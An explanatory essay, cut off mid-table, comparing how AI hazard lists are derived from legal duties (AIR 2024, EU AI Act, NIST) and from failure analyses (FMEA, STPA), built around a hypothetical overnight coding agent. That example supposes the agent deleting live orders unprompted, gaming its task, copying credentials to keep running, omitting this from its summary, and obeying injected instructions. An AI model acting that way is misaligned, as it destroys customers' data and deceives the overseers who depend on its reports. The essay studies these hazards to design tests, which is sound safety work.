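# Deriving AI hazard lists from legal duties and from failure mechanisms

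## What a hazard list is and the two ways of deriving one

A hazard list, or risk taxonomy, sorts what can go wrong with a system into categories. AI developers, auditors and regulators all work from such lists. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) reports that at least 74 now exist for AI. The lists differ a good deal, partly because their makers derived them in different ways. Some makers read laws and company policies and asked what danger each rule is meant to prevent. Others studied how the system works and asked how it could fail. The method matters because a tester who works through a list will probably not look for a hazard that is missing from it.

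A hazard list can be used to choose tests. Galdon Clavell and colleagues, who work at the auditing firm Eticas, follow one entry, the leakage of personal information, from the list to a grade. They measure the share of trials in which the model's output repeats an email address from earlier in its input. To vary the pressure on the model, they show it zero, one or three examples of such a disclosure. For a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, results from a public benchmark were 0%, 51% and 84%. The firm grades on the worst result, so the model received an E, the lowest grade. An average would have hidden how quickly the model stopped refusing as examples were added.

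Hazard lists also help people assign controls. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of ten hazards of AI agents with a principle and some example practices. For agents that gain more access than their task needs, the principle is least privilege, which means a program gets only the permissions its current task requires. For an agent that nobody can stop, one practice is an off switch that works independently of the agent.

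The same categories then serve for reporting and auditing. A company can enter them in a risk register, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as a store of all risks with their priorities, owners and mitigation plans. Eticas's auditors write up each finding once, tag it with a category, and use that record to produce both the client's report and the regulator's submission. A typical assessment covers roughly ten to thirty of the firm's 70 detailed categories, so the list also limits what an auditor examines.

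### Cause, failure mode, hazard, harm and duty

Suppose a worn washer in an office pipe lets water drip onto a corridor floor, and an employee slips and breaks a wrist. The worn washer is the cause. The leak from the pipe is the failure mode, a specific way in which a component, a model or an interaction goes wrong. The wet floor is the hazard, a state or behaviour of a system that can lead to harm. The broken wrist is the harm, meaning the injury or damage itself.

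A legal duty is something that a law, binding rule or enforceable policy requires or forbids. For example, Britain's Workplace (Health, Safety and Welfare) Regulations 1992 require workplace floors to be kept free, "so far as is reasonably practicable", of any substance that may cause a person to slip.

The floor is hazardous even when nobody walks down the corridor. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to one method of hazard analysis, defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. Its example is a nuclear plant that releases radioactive material. The wind may carry the material away from the nearest town. Engineers can't control the wind, but they can control the release, which is a practical reason to distinguish hazard from harm.

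There is a similar reason to separate hazards from causes. Water can reach the corridor from a mop or an open window as well as a bad washer. Leveson and Thomas warn that an analyst who names component failures too early will overlook the less obvious causes.

Not everyone uses the words this way. In ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies, a hazard is any "potential source of harm", which could include the washer as well as the floor. Bengio and colleagues define it as an event or activity with the potential to cause harm. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, complains that AI writers often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably, although risk properly includes the probability and severity of harm. Ordinary English adds to the confusion because, according to a vocabulary entry from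 the IEC, one of the two standards bodies, a phrase such as "toxic hazard" or "drowning hazard" may name either the origin of the danger or the expected harm.

Published AI lists often have the same mixture. Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe catalogues that put "dataset bias" next to "discriminatory outcomes" and "lack of team diversity", which they class as a mechanism, a harm and a root cause respectively. A tester can check for discriminatory outcomes by comparing results between groups of people, and for dataset bias by inspecting the data, but has no test to run on the model for a lack of team diversity. Their own list has some of the same problem, because one of its ten top-level categories, Organisational Readiness, covers the skills and leadership of the organisation deploying the system, which looks more like a cause than a harm. Several entries in the table by Casper and colleagues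 describe missing controls. For example, a failure to record an agent's actions makes an incident harder to investigate, but it is not itself the harmful thing the agent did.

Other lists are each consistent but classify different things. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) describes a taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues that has five categories of harm. It also describes one by Yampolskiy that sorts risks by cause, according to whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether the cause was intentional, and whether it occurred before or after deployment. The same event can be classified under both, but their categories don't match one to one. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), a study of real incidents, avoids this problem by using separate codebooks for harms, failure modes and the people affected.

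### The two derivations

To make a duty-derived list, an analyst collects laws, binding rules and enforceable policies and identifies the danger each one names or presupposes. From the regulation on workplace floors, for example, the analyst would derive "slippery floor". AIR 2024 is a large list of this kind, with 314 risk types taken from regulations and corporate policies.

To make a mechanism-derived list, an analyst draws up a causal model of the system and asks how each part, or each exchange between parts, could go wrong. In one such method, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), the analyst asks how each control action could be unsafe. In the office example, the analyst would start from the pipes and the people who inspect them, and could identify the wet floor as a hazard even if no regulation mentioned it.

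### The example: a coding agent working overnight

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and acting with little human supervision. Suppose an online retailer has an agent that writes and runs software. One evening an engineer asks the agent to speed up the search through customers' orders and have the change running by morning. The agent has permission to change the production database, the live one the business runs on, and no person approves each step.

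The arrangement has six parts:

- The model is a large language model that reads everything so far and produces the next step.
- The instructions are the engineer's request together with the company's standing rules, one of which forbids deleting customer records.
- The tools are a code editor, a command line and a connection to the database, with credentials that allow changes.
- The database holds the customers' accounts and orders.
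- The reviewer is the engineer, who reads the agent's summary and the altered code the next morning.
- The monitoring consists of a log of every command and an automated check that can block a command or raise an alarm.

The model proposes a command, a tool runs it, and the model uses the text of the result to produce the next command. This can happen hundreds of times in a night, and the changes are already live before the reviewer starts work.

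Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding agent in which an automated check replaces the user's approval of each action, allowing safe actions and blocking risky ones. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI tools, thinks this is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, because he considers "confirmation fatigue" real and a person who has to click "OK" every few steps not much of a safeguard.

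The five terms apply to the agent as they do to the corridor. The entries for the agent describe one of several possible versions of the night.

| Term | Wet corridor | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A worn washer | Training that rewarded finished tasks, whatever the agent did to finish them |
| Failure mode | The pipe joint leaks | The model issues a delete command that the task did not call for |
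| Hazard | Water on the floor | Live order records are missing or wrong |
| Harm | A broken wrist | Customers do not get what they paid for, and the company loses money |
| Duty | Keep floors free of slippery substances | Company policy against deleting customer records |

### When the system chooses the harmful action

Product safety has long dealt with products that break and people who misuse them. The standard term for such use is "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which ISO/IEC define as a use the supplier did not intend but which can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". The deleted orders don't fit either case well. The engineer made a sensible request, and the database and every tool worked as instructed. The agent itself chose the harmful step from the many open to it.

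Controlled flight into terrain, which Leveson and Thomas list as an aviation hazard, is a partial precedent. In this hazard, a working aircraft hits a mountain while a pilot or autopilot is steering it. Leveson and Thomas note that an analyst who looks only for technical failures may leave it out.

An agent could run the delete command for several reasons. It might make a mistake, such as confusing the live database with a test copy. It might follow an attacker's instructions hidden in a file or web page it reads, an attack known as prompt injection. Willison treats accidental damage and prompt injection as separate problems and worries more about prompt injection.

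Or the model might be misaligned, meaning it pursues aims or follows tendencies that its developers and users did not intend. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes this from misuse because the system behaves harmfully despite good human intentions.

Misalignment can be mundane. An agent that deletes five years of old orders because a search over fewer records runs faster has done what the engineer literally asked but defeated the purpose of the request. Researchers call this specification gaming. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) has a separate category for agents that resist shutdown or acquire resources beyond their intended scope. It attributes these behaviours to an objective that has diverged from the intended one and that the agent tries to conceal. In the example, such an agent might copy the database credentials to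 another machine and omit this from its morning summary, so the reviewer would be relying on an account written by the system under review. The extreme case is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system.

Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. This definition does not require concealment, so a model that tends to delete orders to work faster counts as misaligned even if it reports the deletions.

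Casper and colleagues observe that failures of agents can do more harm than those of other AI systems because people have fewer chances to intervene. This problem is worse on the night shift, whichever route the agent takes.

An aligned agent can still be unsafe. Khlaaf argues that AI developers have confused safety with whether a system does what was intended, while safety engineers must also ask what harm the intent itself may do. Suppose the engineer had asked the agent to delete the old orders, and the company was legally required to keep them. An agent that complied would be aligned with its user, but the records would still be lost.

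### Missing categories and categories too broad to test

A coverage gap is a hazard that falls within a list's stated scope but fits none of its categories. For example, a list of AI agent hazards has a gap if no category covers an agent that deletes live records without being told to. A list of hazards in AI-generated images doesn't need such a category, because that hazard is outside its scope.

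Breadth is harder to judge. A category called "reliability" covers the deleted orders, so the list's makers can fairly deny that the hazard is missing, but a tester learns almost nothing from it about what to do next. Leveson and Thomas warn against a similar problem in entries such as "Aircraft experiences unsafe flight", where the analyst has written "unsafe" instead of specifying the unsafe condition.

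Galdon Clavell and colleagues split a category when assessing it would take two different methods, and merge two categories when testers would always test them together. By this rule, a list meant to guide testing should split "unauthorised deletion of data" into three entries, because the deletion could result from a mistake, prompt injection or misalignment, and each needs a different test. To test for mistakes, a tester can repeatedly give the agent ordinary tasks on a copy of the database and count the wrong deletions. To test for prompt injection, the tester plants hostile instructions where the agent will read them. To test for misalignment, the tester has to set up a situation in which a forbidden shortcut would help the agent, and must also allow for the possibility that the model recognises the test, which Bengio and colleagues report has become more common.

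A broad heading is fine if more specific entries sit beneath it. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with no more than about seven to ten system-level hazards and refining them afterwards. For example, they refine "aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground" into hazards such as insufficient deceleration on landing, which an engineer can measure.

A hazard can also have a suitably narrow entry and still go untested. The Eticas list includes, as one way personal information can leak, one customer's data appearing in another's session, but the firm's auditors have not yet attached a test to that entry. Because readers can see both the hazard and the empty test slot, this is a shortfall in testing rather than a coverage gap.

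## How a hazard list is derived from legal duties

To derive hazards from duties, an analyst works backwards from a rule to the danger its drafters had in mind. There are five steps:

1. Choose the documents. The analyst decides which countries to include, and whether company policies and non-binding texts count.
2. Extract the duties, by going through each document line by line and copying out whatever it requires or forbids.
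3. State the danger behind each duty. A prohibition usually names it. A requirement often only presupposes one, and the analyst has to work out what it is.
4. Merge duties that guard against the same danger, and note where each one came from.
5. Arrange the results in levels, from specific entries up to broad headings.

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, by Zeng, Klyman and colleagues (2024), gives an example of merging overlapping policies into one list. OpenAI's usage policy forbids tailored legal, medical or financial advice that no qualified professional has reviewed. Google's policy for its Gemma models forbids the unlicensed practice of any profession, including accounting, and also mentions government services. The team recorded legal, medical and financial advice as risks that both policies share. They listed accounting and government services as separate entries because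 no other developer's policy mentioned them.

Stating the danger behind a legal duty takes the most judgement. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires a way to stop certain systems. Its drafters may have feared a system that ignores commands, or one that does damage when it halts halfway through a job. An analyst who lists only one of these dangers will produce a shorter list than the text supports.

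### Articles 14 and 15 of the EU AI Act, read backwards

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets detailed requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that evaluate people's creditworthiness. The retailer's overnight coding agent probably isn't one of them, and the requirements apply to nobody until December 2027 at the earliest. But two of them deal with problems the agent clearly has. The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14* covers human oversight, and *Article 15* covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Reading them backwards gives eight hazards for the agent:

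| Duty | Danger it presupposes | On the overnight agent |
|---|---|---|
| Art. 14: overseers can monitor the system and detect anomalies | Abnormal behaviour goes unnoticed | The agent deletes records from midnight and nobody reads the log until morning |
| Art. 14: overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output | People accept wrong output unchecked | The engineer reads the summary and skips the code |
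| Art. 14: overseers can interpret the output correctly | People misread the output | The summary lists orders as "archived", and the engineer takes this to mean "backed up" |
| Art. 14: overseers can disregard, override or reverse the output | Wrong output takes effect for good | No copy of the deleted orders exists |
| Art. 14: overseers can halt the system in a safe state | The system runs on, or stops at a bad moment | The engineer kills the job when half the orders have moved to a new table |
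| Art. 15: accuracy stays appropriate and consistent throughout the system's life | Output is wrong, or gets worse over time | After a model update, the agent confuses the live database with a test copy |
| Art. 15: the system withstands errors, faults and inconsistencies | A small fault leads to harmful output | The connection drops, a tool returns nothing, and the agent treats a full table as empty |
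| Art. 15: the system withstands unauthorised third parties who exploit its vulnerabilities | An attacker steers the system | A file contains hidden instructions to export customer data |

Some duties add no hazards to this agent's list. Article 14 requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on certain biometric identifications, which is irrelevant to a database. Article 15 requires providers to control feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become its later inputs, but only for systems that go on learning after release. The retailer's model doesn't, but it reads the results of its own commands all night, so an early mistake can lead to more mistakes for hours. A literal reading of the feedback clause would leave that hazard off the list.

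A legal duty can also be too weak to prevent the hazard it addresses. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, examines the consequences of the Act explicitly naming automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The Act requires providers to enable overseers to be aware of this bias, but an engineer who is aware of it may still skip reviewing the code on a busy morning. A tester should therefore measure how often reviewers miss a planted error, not just check whether they were warned.

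Suppose an agent deletes old orders to speed up a search and leaves the deletion out of its summary. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) read the robustness clause of Article 15 as covering unintentional causes and the cybersecurity clause as covering deliberate acts by malicious third parties. The deletion doesn't fit either clause well, because every component worked and no third party was involved.

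Article 14 is more useful, but an analyst can derive only consequences from it, such as "nobody can stop the agent". No duty covers the behaviour that could lead to this, such as "the agent takes steps to avoid being stopped". The article deals with overseers who misread or over-trust the output. A summary that misleads them because the model left something out is a different problem and needs a different test.

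On a generous reading, the deletion could fall under "inconsistencies" or under "model flaws", a phrase at the end of Article 15, but the resulting entry would be too broad to test. The lost orders also may not count at all, since the stated aim of Article 14 is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Customers' personal data may qualify, but the retailer's lost sales don't.

The hazard list depends heavily on which documents the analyst uses. Nolte and colleagues point out that the EU's older Cybersecurity Act defines a cyber threat as any circumstance, event or action that could damage information systems or their users, whether or not anyone intended it. An analyst who included that law could derive the agent's own delete command as a hazard, although again under a very wide heading.

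### AIR 2024

AIR 2024 applies the procedure to 24 documents. Eight come from governments: the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) from the EU, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI from the United States, and five regulations and related texts from China. The other 16 are policies from nine developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Cohere, Mistral, Stability AI, DeepSeek and Baidu. The team read every line, grouped related passages by hand, and reworded them into common categories. It did not use language models for this because the models might have invented entries.

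The resulting hazard list has four levels. For instance, "advice in heavily regulated industries" is a third-level category under "operational misuse", which falls under "system and operational risks".

| Top-level group | Second-level categories | Third-level categories | Specific entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and operational risks | 2 | 6 | 38 |
| Content safety risks | 5 | 17 | 79 |
| Societal risks | 5 | 14 | 52 |
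| Legal and rights-related risks | 4 | 8 | 145 |
| Total | 16 | 45 | 314 |

The list is less varied than its 314 entries suggest. The team produced 72 of them by pairing each kind of privacy violation with each type of sensitive data, and another 60 by pairing discriminatory activities with 20 protected characteristics. These 132 entries make up 42% of the list, but the documents don't describe 132 different ways for a system to go wrong. The pairings are still useful to a tester, because a model may protect health records but leak locations.

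Zeng, Klyman and colleagues left out policies from Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba and 01.AI because they were too general to add any categories. They also left out guidelines, checklists and standards that describe a safe system without listing risks, and responsible scaling policies, in which a developer makes a model's release depend on tests for dangerous capabilities. They wanted risks that companies take legal steps to prohibit, since these compare most directly with prohibitions in government policies.

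That rule is consistent, but it has a large effect on the list. It leaves out OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, and scaling policies, which concern what a model can do. The remaining company documents are mostly acceptable-use policies, in which a developer tells customers what they may not do with its product. A list made from these will mainly contain things that people might do with a model, with little about what a model might do by itself.

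The third-level category "autonomous unsafe operation of systems" is a poor fit for the overnight agent and the online shop's order database, despite its name. The 16 company documents form 13 sets, and only six of these discuss the category explicitly, while more than ten discuss each of the three categories for attacks on computer security. Policies that do mention autonomous operation usually address the risk that someone will put a model in charge of dangerous equipment. The specific entries include nuclear facilities, electrical grids and air traffic control.

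The gap also appears where the law is explicit. China's generative AI rules list the use of generative AI in automated control systems as a key risk. DeepSeek's and Baidu's policies match more than 90% of the categories in those rules but omit this one. Their disclaimers instead make users bear all the risks of using the service.

### AIR-Bench: testing the list by refusals

A team with some of the same members turned the list into a test, *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024). Language models drafted five to ten requests for each of the 314 entries, and people edited them. GPT-4o then rewrote the requests in uncommon dialects or added appeals to authority, and people edited the results. The test has 5,694 prompts, about 18 per entry. In one, the model receives a fictional customer's credit score, income and debts and has to decide on a $50,000 loan.

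GPT-4o also graded the answers. An answer scores 1 if the model refuses, 0.5 if it is ambiguous, and 0 if the model helps, even with a disclaimer. A model's refusal rate is the share of its answers that score 1. Among 22 models, Claude 3 Sonnet had the highest rate, 89%, and DBRX Instruct the lowest, 15%. GPT-4o's grades agreed closely with human grades, with a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement.

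These are 2024 models, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The design of the test matters more for AI agents. Each prompt was written so that a human reader would recognise the risky intention, and the right response is to decline. The engineer's request to speed up a search has no risky intention, and a model that refused it would be useless. AIR-Bench can show whether a model helps a person do something forbidden, but it can't detect a harmful choice during an innocent task, such as deleting the orders while speeding up the search.

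Refusal rates also don't measure how often a hazard will come up. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) multiply the share of AIR-Bench prompts that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku refused 95% of prompts in the hate category and 85% in the sexual content category, but by their formula the model would let through hateful content in about 7 of every 100,000 queries and sexual content in about 900. (The paper prints a figure equivalent to 120 for sexual content, which doesn't match its inputs.) Statutes and usage policies rarely contain request frequencies, so an analyst has to get them elsewhere.

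### NIST's twelve risks

A government can publish a hazard list without deriving it from duties. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), also known as AI 600-1, is a guide to generative AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It names twelve risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear information or capabilities
- confabulation, meaning false content that a model states confidently
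- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias or homogenization
- human-AI configuration, which includes over-reliance and emotional entanglement
- information integrity
- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- value chain and component integration, which covers untraceable or poorly vetted third-party parts

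The executive order that AIR 2024 uses as a source also directed the Commerce Department, through NIST, to produce this guide. NIST drew the twelve risks from an open online working group, public comments and consultations, not from the order itself. It limited the list to risks with existing empirical evidence and excluded "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems. Following the guide is voluntary.

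The list in AI 600-1 is therefore best described as the product of consultation, filtered by evidence. It is not derived from legal duties in the sense used here, or purely from failure mechanisms. NIST explains confabulation by a mechanism, the way a language model predicts the next word from statistical patterns in its training data, while "environmental impacts" is a kind of harm. NIST notes that it named some risks after an outcome and others after their source or the thing at risk.

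The filter required evidence of a hazard before including it, which left a gap in the list's coverage of agents. None of the twelve definitions describes a system that takes a harmful action nobody requested, and in July 2024 there were few such incidents to cite. Requiring evidence first will tend to exclude hazards from systems that people have only begun to use.

### Tracing and comparing entries

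Anyone who doubts an entry in a duty-derived list can look up the clause it came from. This is an advantage over a list written in a workshop, where the reasons for an entry may be hard to reconstruct. The clause also helps an auditor explain to a client why a test is necessary.

Tracing entries back to the law also shows which ones have weak legal support. Zeng, Klyman and colleagues found 23 of their 45 third-level categories in the EU's two laws when they counted recitals, the non-binding passages that explain a law's aims, but only seven with mandatory requirements in the AI Act. Zeng, Yang and colleagues counted 11 "high-risk" and "unacceptable" categories under the same Act. The two teams share several members but got different totals from one statute, which suggests that tracing categories back to the law takes more judgment than it appears to. But because both teams used the same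 named categories, a reader can check the difference against the text.

A common list also makes jurisdictions easier to compare. Seven third-level categories, including automated decision-making and autonomous unsafe operation, appear in EU, US and Chinese texts. But according to the AIR 2024 paper, only the American order mentions the displacement or disempowerment of workers, and only Chinese regulations mention disrupting social order. Company policies together cover more categories than government ones, so the paper concludes that governments could add some requirements without adding to the burden on every company.

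It is harder to use the same comparison to see whether rules change models. OpenAI removed the military category from its usage policy in January 2024, and Zeng, Yang and colleagues connect this with two newer versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo that refused fewer than 10% of military prompts. But one of those versions came out in November 2023, before the policy changed, so the change in the published policy can't fully explain the low refusal rates.

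### Duties that hold whatever the cause

Article 15 is hard to apply to a misaligned agent because it sorts threats by cause, but many duties apply whatever the cause. Britain's rule on workplace floors covers a wet floor whether the water came from a pipe or a mop. The retailer's ban on deleting customer records applies whether the agent made a mistake, obeyed an attacker or took a shortcut. The GDPR requires companies to protect personal data against accidental loss as well as unlawful processing. An analyst who lists the outcome that such a duty is meant to prevent writes "customer records are lost", and that entry stays valid when researchers discover a new way for models to fail.

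The strongest argument for starting from duties seems to be that an analyst can apply an outcome-based duty without a theory of how the system works. An analyst who starts from mechanisms can list only the failures that their model of the system allows for.

*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) turns such duties into a test for agents. It places an agent in a fictional EU organisation and gives it a harmless request that it can carry out lawfully or unlawfully. The researchers wrote 60 requests and expanded them to 600, covering data protection, copyright, competition, discrimination, consumer protection and scientific misconduct. They scored the exact values that the agent passed to its tools, not its reasons, against a guide that cites the relevant law.

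Of seven models, Gemini 2.5 Flash acted lawfully most often, in 55.3% of runs, and Qwen3 14B least often, in 38.1%. Including the text of the law in Gemini's instructions made very little difference. Agents often broke the law although nobody had asked them to, which a refusal test could not have revealed.

The exact rates deserve less weight because all seven models are from 2025 or earlier. In the worst-affected category, the agent called the necessary tool in only about 30% of trials, and the researchers discarded the rest. The benchmark also covers only an agent's first response, so it would miss a deletion two hundred commands later.

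Outcome-based entries give a tester little idea of where to look. "Customer records are lost" would have to be split by cause before anyone could test for it. An analyst can learn from a duty what must not happen, but someone has to study the system to find out how it could happen.

### Missing laws and human wrongdoers

An analyst also can't use an outcome-based duty until someone has written it, and that can take years, as it did for sexual images made of people without their consent. Of the 13 sets of company policies that the AIR 2024 team read, one, from the image-model developer Stability AI, specifically covered non-consensual nudity. The EU has since added a prohibition on AI-generated intimate images of this kind to the AI Act. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (August 2026) gives the prohibition's effective date as 2 December 2026. An analyst using the Act's original prohibitions would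 have found no specific ban on these images. AIR 2024 had the category two years earlier because its team also read company policies.

A hazard list derived from legal duties could likewise miss the overnight agent copying the database credentials to another machine so that it can keep running. Acceptable-use policies prohibit customers from stealing credentials but offer much less guidance on a model that takes them for its own purposes. The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models addresses loss of control, but it did not yet exist when the team compiled its list.

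Legislators and companies mostly write prohibitions for people, partly because rules need someone to answer for a breach, and people can pay fines or lose their accounts. This makes sense as law, but it gives the analyst entries such as "a user commits fraud with the model". To adapt such an entry for AI agents, the analyst has to remove the human wrongdoer and ask whether the same thing could still happen. Fraud could still happen if an agent with a sales target misled customers, but malicious celebration of a massacre probably couldn't.

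A more recent dataset, from *Safety Compliance* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2025), rests on the same assumption. The paper argues that existing safety taxonomies are ad hoc and that the AI Act and the GDPR should serve as the taxonomy instead. It treats each law as a tree, with general provisions at the root and detailed clauses at the tips. For each path from root to tip, a language model writes one case that the law prohibits and one that it permits. This produced 1,684 cases for the AI Act and 1,012 for the GDPR.

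The method covers every clause, but its prompt requires the language model to identify a plaintiff and a defendant in every case. An AI agent that goes wrong can therefore appear only as something a person or company is liable for.

### Political rules

Some legal duties protect a government from its citizens. The Chinese texts in AIR 2024, for example, include risks such as "subverting state power" and "undermining national unity". Zeng, Klyman and colleagues say that requiring companies to avoid some of these risks is censorship, and that covering more categories isn't always good. They kept the entries anyway because they aimed to record what the rules contain.

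That is reasonable in a comparison of laws, but it causes trouble when the list becomes a safety test, because AIR-Bench gives a model credit for refusing in every category. A model that declined to help with a political protest could score as safer than one that helped. A user of the list can delete those entries, but has to justify this by some idea of harm that doesn't come from the documents. Deriving hazards from legal duties shows what a lawmaker wanted to prevent, but not whether it would have hurt anyone.

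Lists from consultation can come under political pressure too. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its general framework, according to a notice on NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The instruction applies to this parent document and not to AI 600-1, but two of AI 600-1's twelve risks, information integrity and environmental impacts, cover similar topics.

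### When a rule is repealed

On 20 January 2025, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked the American order used in AIR 2024. Most of the categories that AIR 2024 identified in the order also appear in other documents.

The category for workers is in a worse position. Its four entries are undermining workers' rights, worsening job quality, excessive surveillance and harmful disruption of the labour force. The AIR 2024 paper attributes them to the order alone. Zeng, Yang and colleagues attribute the broader category to the AI Act as well, so its legal basis now depends on which paper is right about the Act. Employers can still use AI to watch their staff, so deleting the entries would leave out a hazard that still exists, but the list's makers can no longer cite the rule that justified including them.

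The same order led to AI 600-1, but the document's twelve risks were based on evidence and consultation. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still listed the document in 2026.

The AIR 2024 team called its list a work in progress and said it would update the list as policies changed. No later edition appears to have come out, so the list reflects the rules as of the first half of 2024. Newer work has tended to start again from the statutes. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) uses software engineers' methods for analysing specifications to extract the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It derives an "AI Act Risk Source List" from these requirements and uses the list to check the coverage of existing taxonomies. Because its entries are sources of risk, the list goes some way towards describing the causes of harm rather than the harms that rules forbid.

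Legal dates can change even for a hazard list written in 2026. In May 2026, the EU agreed to postpone the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including Articles 14 and 15, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* describes the kind of requirements in the Act as stable but their timing as volatile. An analyst can allow for this by recording the rule, its date and its current status beside each hazard, and by keeping the hazard on the list when only the status changes.

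## How a hazard list is derived from an analysis of how a system fails

Methods for deriving hazards from failure mechanisms differ mainly in how they describe the system. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works from a list of parts, and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) works from a diagram of what controls what. Both come from safety engineering, where people use them on aircraft and cars. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that few developers of machine-learning products use either method, and attributes this to the time the methods take and their reliance on experienced analysts.

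### Failure mode and effects analysis

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, set out FMEA in five steps:

1. Divide the system into parts.
2. Write down what each part should do.
3. For each part, list the ways it could fail to do this, with the causes and effects of each failure.
4. Score each failure for severity, likelihood and detectability, and multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number.
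5. Choose measures to prevent or limit the failures.

Each score runs from 1 to 5, so the risk priority number runs from 1 to 125. (The paper's printed scale gives a 5 to the failures that are easiest to detect. FMEA normally does the opposite, so that hidden failures rank higher.)

For the retailer's overnight coding agent, step 3 might begin like this, with one failure for each part:

| Part | What it should do | How it could fail | Effect |
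|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Choose the next command | Chooses a delete command that the task did not call for | Live order records are missing |
| Instructions | State the task and its limits | The ban on deleting customer records drops out of the model's context during a long run | The model plans without the ban |
| Tools | Run commands and return results | A command times out and the tool returns "done" | The model builds on a step that never happened |
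| Database | Store accounts and orders | The disk fills up | The shop can't take new orders |
| Reviewer | Catch mistakes | The engineer reads the summary and skips the code | A faulty change stays live |
| Monitoring | Log commands and block dangerous ones | The log stops recording | Nobody can reconstruct the night |

FMEA is good at finding mundane failures, such as a full disk, because the analyst has to write something for every part. Someone worried about misaligned models could easily forget such failures. The analysis also works upwards from small parts, with the effect of each failure becoming a failure mode of the larger part that contains it.

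The row for the model is the least useful. The model chooses the next command, so every harmful command it might choose counts as a failure. The table doesn't help the analyst decide which of these commands to consider or when they are likely.

FMEA also examines only one cause of an effect at a time. Suppose the engineer pauses the nightly backup to speed up the work on the search, and the agent then deletes an old table because the company's documentation describes a nightly backup. Either step would be harmless without the other, and neither is a component failure.

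Fault tree analysis is better suited to combinations of events. The analyst starts from a hazard, such as "orders lost for good", and works backwards, joining the events that could cause it with AND and OR. In this example, the agent has to delete the orders AND there has to be no usable backup, which could happen because someone paused backups OR because the disk filled up. The tree shows the smallest sets of events that are enough to cause the hazard, and so where one more safeguard would help. But the analyst has to know the hazard before drawing the tree.

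### STPA's four steps

STPA treats an accident as a failure to control something, whether or not a part broke. The *STPA Handbook* gives four steps:

1. Define the losses that matter and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, a diagram in which controllers send commands down to whatever they control and feedback comes back up.
3. Take each command, or "control action", and find the circumstances in which it would be unsafe. There are four possibilities: giving it causes a hazard; not giving it causes a hazard; it comes too early, too late or out of order; or it stops too soon or goes on too long.
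4. Work out what could lead a controller to each unsafe action, and what could make a safe action go wrong afterwards.

A controller can be a person, a program or an organisation. Each has a process model, which is its beliefs about what it controls, and a control algorithm, which is how it chooses commands based on those beliefs. A controller with false beliefs can choose a dangerous command even if its reasoning is sound and every part works.

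Thomas (2024), who co-wrote the handbook, illustrates this with a landing spacecraft whose computer has to shut off the thrusters on touchdown. As the legs unfold they vibrate, the computer receives a touchdown signal, and it shuts off the thrusters in mid-air. According to slides from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, the engines stopped 40 metres above the surface. The software was reading the sensors at that point only because engineers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. The sensors had detected a real movement, and the software requirements didn't mention false signals from the legs.

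An engineer doing an FMEA would ask how the sensor could fail, but this sensor didn't fail. An engineer using STPA asks when the shut-off command would be dangerous, and then what could make the computer wrongly register a landing. These questions direct attention towards the legs without assuming a fault, although somebody still has to know that the legs vibrate.

### The overnight agent's delete command

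Suppose the retailer's agent decides to speed up the search by building a new table, copying the customers' orders into it and deleting them from the old one. In step 1, the analyst might list two hazards: live order records are missing or wrong, and people without permission can read customers' details.

In step 2, the analyst draws the engineer above the agent and the agent above the database. The engineer controls the agent through the task, the standing rules and a stop command. The agent controls the database through its tools, and the automated check can block a command before it reaches the database. The agent receives the text of each result as feedback, and the engineer receives the log and the morning summary.

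In step 3, the analyst takes the command "delete these records" and goes through the four possibilities:

| Possibility | When it is unsafe | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Given | The agent deletes the old orders although the new table lacks some of them | Records are missing |
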